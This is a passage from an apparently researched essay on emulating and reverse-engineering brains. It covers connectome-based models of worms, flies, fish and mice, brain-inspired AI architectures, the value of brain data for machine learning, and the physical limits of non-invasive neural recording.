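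Schons replies that researchers lacked data. Computing power was never the problem, because a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had the worm's wiring diagram but lacked electrical measurements for all but a few of its ion channels, so its developers borrowed values from other species. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and they could not record from large numbers of neurons until later.

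In one experiment in the 2025 survey, researchers trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. Judging by how fast the errors shrank with more data, predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

The reply is right about computing power, but it also weakens the case for copying a human brain from a scan. Modellers had the worm's wiring for 40 years, and wiring is most of what a scan of a dead human brain would provide. In a 2023 experiment, researchers activated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Nobody could run that experiment on a whole human brain.

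The worm may be an unusually bad case, however. Most of its neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on chemicals that bypass the synapses. No large institute has tried to collect the full dataset, either. A 2023 proposal to measure how every worm neuron responds to its inputs assumed thousands of hours of experiments, which is modest compared with the mouse projects. The worm is therefore a strong objection to the idea that a wiring diagram is enough, but a weaker one to emulation in general.

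### The fruit fly's brain

The fruit fly is a better test of how well a brain can be copied from its wiring. FlyWire, a map of an adult female's brain, includes about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent a combined 33 working years correcting the tracing.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned 127,400 of these neurons into a running model. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and software predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter determine whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The other electrical values come from earlier fly research, except for how far a single synapse shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. The team tuned that value using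 a known feeding reflex, in which sugar on the fly's taste neurons leads a motor neuron called MN9 to lift the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ.

When the team activated the sugar neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs. So the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then tested the model's predictions on living flies, engineered so that light would activate one chosen cell type at a time. They tested 106 cell types in the feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of these would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. But only 14 cell types made the fly extend its proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. The model found 10 of those 14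 with one false alarm, which is more informative than its overall score and still impressive for a model with a single tuned number.

Grooming was a more independent test because the team had tuned the model on feeding. Stimulating the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons activated a small group of neurons that make real flies clean their antennae. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was 91% accurate overall across 164 predictions, but Shiu co-wrote their survey.

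Most of the virtual brain was never active, though Schons writes that it was "silenced" so as not to interfere with feeding. Every neuron in the model starts at zero spikes a second and fires only if the stimulated neurons drive it, whereas many neurons in a living brain fire without any stimulus. Even a strong sugar signal activated just 455 neurons, less than 0.4% of the total.

This silence explains one of the model's mistakes. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model brain is silent, so there is nothing to inhibit and activating Phantom has no effect. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which relies on signalling chemicals that do not appear in a wiring diagram. When Shiu and colleagues disabled, only in the Usnea cells, a gene that neurons need to make these chemicals, feeding suffered as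 if the cells themselves were silent.

### Eon's fly and its body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported that the company described it as a complete brain emulation. A text on the website Human Progress described the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

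Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and describes a combination of published parts. The brain is mainly the model by Shiu and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts virtual events, such as contact with sugar or dust, into activity in the matching sensory neurons. It then updates the brain, reads a few output neurons, and passes their activity to controllers that move the body. The new position changes what the fly senses next.

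The brain model's output determines when the simulated fly walks, turns, grooms or feeds, but controllers that engineers had trained to imitate real flies produce the leg movements. Two neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and a third, oDN1, sets forward speed. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each affects the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain. It also has about 33,000 neurons in its nerve cord, which the model leaves out. The simulated fly has a separate model of the visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it barely influences behaviour.

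Neuroscientists at the University of Washington responded with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected the worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial neural network that linked the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. The researchers concluded that realistic walking is not evidence that the body is connected to the right brain.

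*The digital sphinx* has also drawn criticism from reviewers for the journal eLife. One of the three agreed that Eon's talk of "brain uploading" was deceptive, but wanted the experiment repeated with random wiring in place of the worm's, since the paper had only asserted that this would work as well. Another noted that worm circuits can produce rhythms, which walking needs, so the worm's wiring may have contributed something after all.

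Eon's fly also differs from the sphinx in that Eon set the links between brain and body by hand instead of training them, and the fly's brain model had already passed tests against real flies. The wiring therefore explains why sugar leads to feeding and touch to grooming, since the model made those connections before it had a body. It explains little or nothing about how the fly walks. Steering is somewhere in between. The obvious test is to shuffle the wiring and run the same fly again, but Eon Systems doesn't report doing this. It says that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

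*The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post from Nexithon Technologies, credits Eon's fly with "91% behavior accuracy". Eon's own account does not include this figure. It appears to be the survey's score for the earlier model without a body.

### The male fly map

A newer map could replace some of the hand-built parts. It covers one male fly's brain and nerve cord, including the circuits that control the legs. According to Nexithon Technologies, the mapping team published it in *Cell* in September 2026 after about 44 working years of proofreading, and it contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. Only 40% of those connections have a proofread neuron at both ends, so the map is still incomplete despite its high neuron count.

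Within weeks, hobbyists were running it in video games. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a version that uses the same kind of simple neuron as the 2024 model and compresses the wiring to 23 megabytes by dropping every connection with fewer than five synaptic contacts. Fly-sized models evidently take little computing power to run and are easy to share, but a fly moving around in Minecraft is no evidence that its neurons behave like a real fly's. A better use of the map would be to let the nerve cord's own wiring move a simulated body's legs and compare the result with real flies.

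### The zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can film nearly its whole brain. The ZAPBench dataset, released in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one larva. Experimenters held its head still in gel and showed it flashes of light and moving patterns. Sensors on its motor nerves detected its attempts to swim, and the scene moved to match.

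The film has only about one frame a second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage can show individual spikes at more than 200 frames a second, but so far only in a quarter to a third of one fish's brain.

Programs trained on ZAPBench predict the next moment of activity better than activity further ahead. Training one of them on two additional fish did not improve it. That program uses no wiring data and has no body, so it is a simulation in the strict sense. Researchers have also imaged the ZAPBench fish's brain with an electron microscope, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Modellers would then have wiring and nearly complete activity from the same vertebrate brain, and could test how well one predicts the other.

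In a smaller test in 2024, researchers mapped about 3,000 neurons in a part of a fish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. They then built a very simple model that used the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 other fish. Like the fly's feeding reflex, this is a well-studied circuit with a narrow job.

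### The mouse

The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex over six days, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had corrected the reconstructions of just over 1,700 axons. It is the best mammalian dataset for learning how structure relates to activity, but it covers one five-hundredth of the brain, and most of its long-range inputs come from outside the sample.

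Nobody has a working model of a whole mouse brain. One of the most careful partial models, published by the Allen Institute in Seattle in 2020, contains about 52,000 detailed neurons from the visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. Its developers inferred the connections from many separate experiments and adjusted them to match recorded firing rates. The model also reproduced the neurons' preferences for lines moving in particular directions. In 2023, however, researchers found that it did not match a different electrical measurement, which showed that fitting the earlier data had not been enough to get the circuit right. They improved the model by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback connections.

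### Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project and Fudan's model

The best-known forecasts in this field were far too optimistic. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, said in 2009 that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. From 2013 to 2023, the European Union funded the Human Brain Project, which Markram initially led. It produced useful simulation software and brain-inspired computers, but neither it nor Blue Brain built a working model of the human brain.

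Blue Brain's most significant recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. It has one neuron for every 20,000 in a human brain. The neurons are very detailed, but the builders had no connectome, so they placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close, and pruned the connections to match average synapse densities. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting brain has realistic statistics but not a real brain's connections.

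People draw different lessons from the failure. Zanichelli and colleagues emphasise the missing wiring data. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a "failed" mega-project and takes it as a warning that adding biological detail may not lead to understanding. Blue Brain can't show which lesson is right, because its builders never had data on the real connections between the neurons they modelled in detail.

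Fudan University's model matched the human brain's number of neurons by simplifying almost everything else. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, divided an MRI scan of Jianfeng Feng's brain into voxels and gave each one neurons in proportion to its grey matter. A second type of scan, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, supplied the probability that any two voxels are connected, but this type of scan cannot show which way signals travel. Each voxel in the cortex represented about 830,000 neurons, and the program drew their individual connections at random from these probabilities. Neurons in the cortex received about 1,000 synapses each, compared with up to 10,000 in a real brain, and the connections could not change through learning.

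The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the model's slowest result, from a run in which its neurons fired about 30 times a second, far more often than real neurons usually do. Better hardware would make the model faster but would not remove the guesswork from its wiring.

The model's match to Feng's brain is also weaker than its best score suggests. At rest, its simulated blood-oxygen signal correlated with the real scan at 0.93, but the fitting procedure kept adjusting the model to follow that scan. For a harder test, Lu and colleagues used a scan of one of them looking at pictures. They fitted only the region that receives visual input and let the signal spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation fell to 0.53, and to 0.35 in the brainstem. Even a perfect score would leave open the main question of whether individual neurons behave correctly, because the blood-oxygen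 signal is averaged over hundreds of thousands of them.

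## Can AI be built from what the brain teaches, without copying one?

Reverse-engineering a brain means working out its design well enough to build a different machine on the same principles. An AI developer wants to know the architecture (which parts exist and how they connect), the goals that learning serves, and the rules that turn experience into skill. The developer can leave out anything that doesn't contribute to the computation. For example, a neuron needs ion pumps to stay alive and spikes to carry a signal down a long fibre, but a program can pass a number directly from one step to the next.

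Artificial neural networks already leave out nearly all the biological detail of the brain's circuits. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. In a 2019 article in *Science*, the computer scientist Shimon Ullman called this a "highly reductionist" way to model cortical circuits and said it had led to remarkable successes.

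### What AI has borrowed so far

Researchers disagree about how much credit neuroscience deserves for those successes. Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the space of possible designs for general AI is vast and probably contains few that work, so developers should study the brain, the only one known to work. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, reviewed the history and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but ideas passed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

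Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, are the best evidence that neuroscience can help build AI. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they named simple cells, responded to a line at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, which they named complex cells, responded to the same line anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

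In 1980 the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima turned this arrangement into a program, the neocognitron. One layer detects small patterns at every position in an image, and the next responds if a pattern appears anywhere nearby. Further pairs of layers combine small patterns into larger ones, so the program can still recognise a written character that has moved.

In 1989 Yann LeCun's team at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. They used backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Backpropagation did not come from brain recordings, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything like it. Convolutional networks also reuse the same weights at every position in the image, which the cortex cannot do because each neuron has its own synapses. The big improvement came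 in 2012, when researchers had over a million labelled photographs and fast graphics processors. Neuroscience supplied the layout, but making it useful took fifty years and a lot of engineering.

Temporal-difference learning has a different history. It is a way to learn from rewards that arrive late, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The learner keeps an estimate V(s) of how much reward will follow from each situation s. When situation s leads to situation s′ and a reward r, the learner calculates its error:

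δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below one that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds a small fraction of δ to V(s), so it can improve its estimate at every step instead of waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey gets juice a second later. At first every estimate is zero, so the juice produces a large positive error. Over many trials the estimates just before the juice rise, then the ones before those, until the light predicts the juice. The error now occurs when the light comes on, because the monkey could not foresee it, and the expected juice produces no error. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is negative at the moment the juice should have arrived.

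Wolfram Schultz found this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons. The neurons fired in bursts when the monkeys got unexpected juice, later fired at the signal that predicted the juice, and paused when the predicted juice didn't come. In 1996 and 1997, Schultz and the theorists Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski showed that the equation explained these recordings. The algorithm came first and then explained the brain data, which fits Gershman's reading of the history. Sutton's work did draw on psychology, because he and Andrew Barto had been modelling how animals learn to associate one event with another, but that research relied on watching behaviour and didn't require looking inside a brain.

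The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is even less based on the brain. Its main operation, attention, compares each word fragment in a text with others and averages the information they hold, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 because translation programs, which had to squeeze a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, did badly on long sentences. In 2017 a team at Google removed the loops that earlier networks used to carry information from word to word, so that chips could process all the words in parallel during training. The cortex is full of loops, so this change made the design less like a brain.

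A brain-like layout may still help when data is scarce. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 vision models by how well their internal activity predicted recordings from human and monkey brains. With little training, CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired loops, did much better than vision transformers. With more training, the transformers caught up and some overtook it, so even at matching brain activity, more data could make up for a less brain-like design.

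This history weakens the case that Hassabis and colleagues made in 2017. Largely without neuroscience, engineers have since found a second kind of design, besides the brain, that can do much of what people do. The brain could still offer ideas that transformers lack, and two research programmes have tried to identify them.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It produces useless outputs early in life and improves only through experience, like a neural network that starts with random weights. The steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains instincts that the genome specifies. It can trigger some actions directly, and it sends the learning subsystem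 the rewards and other signals that guide its training. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex run similar learning algorithms, but their steering subsystems reward the squirrel for burying nuts and the person for gaining status.

The division would explain why animals process the same sights twice. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a hawk. The genome cannot connect this reflex to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories after birth and no gene can specify which neurons will represent birds. The brainstem therefore has its own crude visual system, with a fixed link between detecting the shape and running away.

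Byrnes also notes that the telencephalon, which consists mostly of learning areas, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This fits the idea that flexible intelligence needs a large learning system. But some parrots reach 77%, so the proportion alone cannot explain why people differ so much from other animals.

In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone endorses this account. In 2016 he had proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, which are scores that different parts of the cortex learn to improve. Most language models begin with a single score, for how well they predict the next word fragment. If Marblestone is right, the brain's cost functions are the most valuable thing left for AI to borrow.

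A builder would not need to copy all of the brain's innate drives. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to need some form of curiosity at the start of training, and perhaps a built-in tendency to attend to people and speech, but not hunger or a fear of spiders. It could also work without social instincts, which is one reason he worries about safety.

### Is building easier than understanding?

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes argues that building brain-inspired AI takes far less knowledge than explaining the whole brain. His example is a group of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Researchers have had its wiring diagram for decades and still cannot fully explain how it works. But its function is simply to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code.

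Evolved solutions need not be tidy. Byrnes compares brain circuits with an electronic circuit that the researcher Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996 by repeated selection. It worked with only 37 logic gates, partly by exploiting stray electrical effects that no engineer would have planned, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes expects the brain to be full of such tricks, but he argues that people can work out what useful thing a circuit does and write ordinary code that does the same. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he compares the builder's task to knowing how to train a convolutional network, which doesn't require being able to explain any of the millions of weights that result.

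Byrnes concludes, surprisingly, that the main principles of human intelligence will be much easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. One reader objected that "principles" here means general algorithms for humans but every molecular detail for the worm. The objection is fair, and Byrnes added a clarification along those lines. The claim is then that explaining how a brain produces one known set of abilities is easier than explaining everything a nervous system does for survival, which is plausible but much less surprising.

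Byrnes's argument has a bigger weakness in the steering subsystem, which consists of the brainstem and hypothalamus. He is most confident that the argument holds for the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about the steering subsystem, where an instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no neat explanation of what it calculates. Yet on his own theory, a learning system needs some of those innate drives to develop general intelligence. His argument therefore works only if the necessary drives are few and simple, or if engineers can invent substitutes. He also says it is only his gut feeling that people already roughly understand the cortical algorithm, and acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries.

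### Hawkins's thousand brains

Jeff Hawkins has tried to build working software from his theory of cortical columns, small patches that run through the full thickness of the cortex. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) sets out a plan for AI made of many copies of one learning module modelled on a column.

In Hawkins's theory, each column learns its own models of whole objects. As a fingertip or a patch of the retina moves over an object, its column combines what is sensed with where on the object it is sensed. A single fingertip has to explore a cup for a while before its column can identify the cup. Several fingers can identify it immediately because their columns share information and settle on the one object that fits all their inputs.

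The project's software, Monty, works on these principles. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Leadholm, Clay and colleagues tested it on recognising household objects and their orientation, and argued that current AI lacks the brain's ability to learn quickly and continually. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists low power use and the need for little training data among the expected benefits.

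The gap in learning speed may be smaller than this suggests. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 post, argues that the thirty hours a teenager is often said to need to learn to drive come after nearly two decades of learning about the world. A fair comparison would count those years too. A critic commenting on the post accepted this point about driving but argued that today's methods still fall short of general intelligence.

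Monty is also still at an early stage. In the question session of the Thousand Brains Project's *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked about the largest scale the team had trained it at and how it would extend to abstract thought and planning. Recognising a cup by touch is a good test of a theory of columns, but it provides little evidence about whether the same module can learn language or mathematics. Hawkins and Byrnes both assume that the cortex repeats one general algorithm. If different areas rely on many different algorithms, both programmes become much harder.

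### Neuroscience methods applied to a computer chip

Neither programme can succeed unless researchers can derive the right principles from brain data. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether standard methods can do this by applying them to a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors, all of one type, that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. A team of enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope, traced its wiring and built a simulation that shows the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect wiring diagram and a complete, noise-free recording. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

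They first disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain area. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 affected only one or two games. These transistors carry out general steps, such as part of an addition, that one game needed during start-up and another did not, so they aren't dedicated to a particular game such as Donkey Kong.

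Jonas and Kording then treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors switched most often at a particular screen brightness, much as neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at a particular angle. They examined five of these transistors, and none directly controlled the brightness. When they averaged activity over whole regions of the chip, they found rhythms that looked like brain waves but were only by-products of the computation. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but it missed the influence in the opposite direction.

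The last method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

An engineer would explain that the chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction, decodes it, applies it to the numbers in the registers and stores the result. None of the methods found this cycle, because they linked single transistors or regional averages to the game on the screen. The explanation lies between those levels, in modules such as the adder, which consist of many transistors and serve every game. Starting a game also uses many modules at once, so the experiments could not separate their contributions. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that disabling transistors would have been more informative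 if they could have made the chip repeat one operation.

Findings from a microprocessor may not generalise to brains, and Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be cautious about this. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, and brain areas may be more specialised than regions of a chip. But most of the other differences should have made the chip easier to understand, because it has one type of component and no randomness, and the experimenters could change anything in it.

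A better reply is that neuroscientists can choose simpler behaviours to study. Shiu and colleagues did this with feeding in flies, where a short neural pathway connects taste to the mouthparts. This approach works for reflexes, but nobody has shown that it works for reasoning or planning, the abilities AI developers would most like to borrow.

Byrnes's approach avoids part of the problem because researchers would start with ideas about useful algorithms and then look for them in the brain. Dopamine research succeeded this way, because theorists already had the equation that made sense of the recordings. Jonas and Kording accepted that testing a proposed structure would be reasonably easy, but warned that there are enormously many possible models and that guessing may never succeed if the brain is not simple. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence against expecting principles to emerge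 from more data alone, but much weaker evidence against a search that starts from a good theory.

The chip study also gives some support to copying the brain. The chip's wiring diagram was enough to build a simulation that ran the games perfectly, even though the analyses explained almost nothing. But the enthusiasts who built the simulation already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and researchers don't know this for most neurons.

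### A model trained on mouse brain recordings

A newer approach uses machine learning to predict brain activity before trying to explain it. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded from about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. They trained a shared neural network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons.

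The full model has four parts. One uses the position of the mouse's eyes to work out what it could see, and another uses its running and pupil size to estimate how alert it was. A shared core processes the video together with this information, and a final part converts the core's output into a prediction of each neuron's activity. To model a new mouse, Wang and colleagues kept the core fixed and trained only the other three parts.

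The researchers scored predictions by their correlation with the real responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. For new mice watching new videos, models with the shared core needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to pass 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour.

The harder test used types of image not included in training, such as moving dots and drifting striped patches. With 16 minutes of ordinary video from a new mouse, the shared-core model scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. A model trained on that mouse alone again needed more than an hour to do as well. The shared core had evidently learned something general about how mouse visual cortex responds, although scores in this range still leave much of the activity unexplained.

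The model is a simulation rather than an emulation, because its core consists of standard machine-learning components and no unit in it represents a particular neuron or synapse. It also covers only part of the brain and does not model how a mouse learns. It still contains some information about anatomy. Wang and colleagues used it to classify neuron types in the MICrONS mouse, and related studies used it to predict which neurons connect. But the model does not use those connections to make its own predictions.

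In reverse-engineering, the model is mainly useful as a stand-in for the animal. Researchers can show it millions of images, long after the mouse has died, and then check the most interesting results in another mouse. They still have to explain what they find, and a large network, like a brain, is hard to explain. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) describes one way to make this easier, using smaller networks that are much simpler to analyze. The experimenters recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice, kept the 14,504 that responded reliably, and found that networks with just two main layers could predict their responses well.

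### Can brain data improve AI directly?

Some researchers train AI directly on brain recordings, without first explaining how the brain works. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained copies of three small language models so that their internal activity no longer predicted brain scans of people reading stories, while keeping their ability to predict text. These copies did worse across more than 200 language tests than control copies trained the same way with the scans in shuffled order. Other copies, trained to match the scans better, did better than the original models, especially on grammar and meaning.

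The improvement matters more for AI developers than the damage does. Brain activity during reading reflects the meaning of the text, so removing everything that predicts the scans probably also removes information about meaning. Removing what predicts any other measurement related to meaning might do the same damage. The damage was also inconsistent in GPT-2, one of the three models. The largest model had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems.

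Brain recordings can also make vision models more brain-like. When Gokce and colleagues trained such models further on a mixture of recordings and labelled photographs, the models generally predicted brain activity better, and more recordings brought larger gains. One noisy set of scalp recordings made the predictions slightly worse. The gains do not show that the models became more capable, because predicting brain activity is a different goal from recognising objects.

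Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, calculated how many ordinary training examples brain recordings could replace. In their simplified mathematical model, even unlimited brain data is worth at most

v = σ²(D − d)² / (Dm²)

extra labelled examples once a developer already has a great many. D is the number of dimensions in the input, such as the pixels of an image, and d is the smaller number that the recorded brain activity responds to. The noise in the labels is σ², and m measures how much of the task depends on features missing from the recordings. Brain data helps by showing which features of the input a learner can ignore, so it is worth most when d and m are small.

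One example from Lewis and colleagues uses images of 4,096 pixels, with d = 410 and m = 0.05. If the noise in the labels is as strong as the signal, the limit is about 1.3 million examples. Brain data would then be very valuable to someone with ten thousand labelled images but almost worthless to someone with a billion. Cost narrows the case further, because in their budget example a developer should buy no brain data once a brain recording costs 20 times as much as a human label. They chose settings that favour brain data, but the figures are only a rough guide because their model is linear, unlike real brains and AI systems.

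These results suggest that brain data is most useful for tasks where other examples are scarce. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to train general-purpose models directly on human brain activity. It argues that speech and writing reveal only part of what happens in a brain, and that recordings could supply some of the rest. How much they could supply depends on their quality. In one of the reading experiments that Merlin and Toneva used, the scanner took one image every two seconds, and each person read four words in that time.

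## Why can't single neurons be read through the skull?

Researchers can record brain activity from outside an intact head in several ways, but each measurement combines the activity of at least thousands of neurons. Four separate obstacles prevent them from isolating single neurons, though people often blame the skull for scrambling the signal. Better engineering can remove only some of these obstacles.

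Averaging happens when one sensor adds up the signals of many cells. Scattering deflects light or sound as it passes through tissue and bone, so a wave from a single point arrives from many directions. Attenuation weakens a signal until it can't be distinguished from noise. The inverse problem is that many patterns of activity inside the head would produce the same readings outside it.

Scattering is the most promising of these problems to solve, because it rearranges information without destroying it. An engineer who has measured how the tissue deflects each part of a wave can calculate backwards to the source. Averaging loses information, because many patterns of neural activity can produce the same reading, however good the sensor is. Knowledge from outside the readings can rule out some of these patterns. Calculation also can't recover a signal that is far weaker than the noise.

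### Neurons in a cubic millimetre

How many neurons share a measurement depends on how densely they are packed. *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a density of about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre for the human temporal cortex, and all the human counts below use that figure. At this density, a neuron's nearest neighbour is about 19 micrometres away.

The average for the whole brain is nearly three times as high, at about 72,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, but the densely packed cerebellum, at the back of the head, raises it. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the cortex has only 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total. Perkowitz's *Plug me in* gives the cortex more than 80 billion, which is roughly the number in the whole brain.

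Other measurements of the cortex give similar neuron densities. *A formalism for the long-distance magnetic field generated by populations of neurons* (2021) uses a cortical surface of 180,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.6 millimetres. With 16 billion neurons, that gives 34,000 per cubic millimetre. The figures for one hemisphere in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* give only 17,000, but that count is too low because some tissue was lost in slicing. An error of this size would not change the conclusions below.

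At a thickness of 2.6 millimetres, the cortex has about 67,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre of its surface, or 6.7 million per square centimetre.

### Electricity

Even inside the brain, an electrode has to be very close to a neuron to pick up its spikes. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, calculated how close. Right beside the cell, a spike measures 0.1 to 1 millivolts, and its voltage falls to 37% of its previous value with every further 28 micrometres. If the spike starts out 100 times as strong as the noise, the two are equal at a distance of

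r = 28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

Reducing the noise tenfold would extend the range only to about 190 micrometres. Consistent with this estimate, researchers using silicon probes detected few neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160.

An electrode on the scalp is a centimetre or more from the cortex, which is at least 50 times too far. At such distances the voltage falls less steeply, roughly with the square of the distance, but the currents that make up a spike flow in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel. Spikes are also so short that those from different neurons rarely coincide. By contrast, the voltage changes that synapses cause in a receiving neuron last for tens or even hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up, according to *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research*.

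Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, picks up mainly synaptic currents. Most come from pyramidal cells, large neurons that lie side by side in the cortex. EEG therefore mostly reflects the input that large groups of neurons receive and contains little trace of the spikes they send, which seriously limits its use for copying a brain.

*Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) puts the strength of one pyramidal cell's response at about 20 femtoampere-metres (current multiplied by the distance it flows). The source of a typical scalp response is about 10 nanoampere-metres, 500,000 times as strong.

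The skull then blurs the combined signal from these cells. Brain tissue conducts electricity better than bone, and *Comparison of EEG Source Localization Using Simplified and Anatomically Accurate Head Models* reports that published estimates of the ratio range from 8 to 80. Current spreads sideways beneath the bone before it crosses, so a small active patch of cortex produces a broad, weak pattern on the scalp.

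People with epilepsy provide the best evidence of how large a patch of cortex has to be for scalp electrodes to detect its activity. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skull to find where seizures begin, and researchers can record from the scalp at the same time. *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans* (Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues, 2024) reviews these experiments. In one, scalp electrodes detected 90% of the abnormal discharges that involved more than 10 square centimetres of cortex, and none that involved less than 6. The sheets of electrodes on the brain may have blocked some of the signal, and a simulation that allowed for this lowered the minimum to between 4 and 8 square centimetres. Even 4 square centimetres of cortex contain about 27 million neurons.

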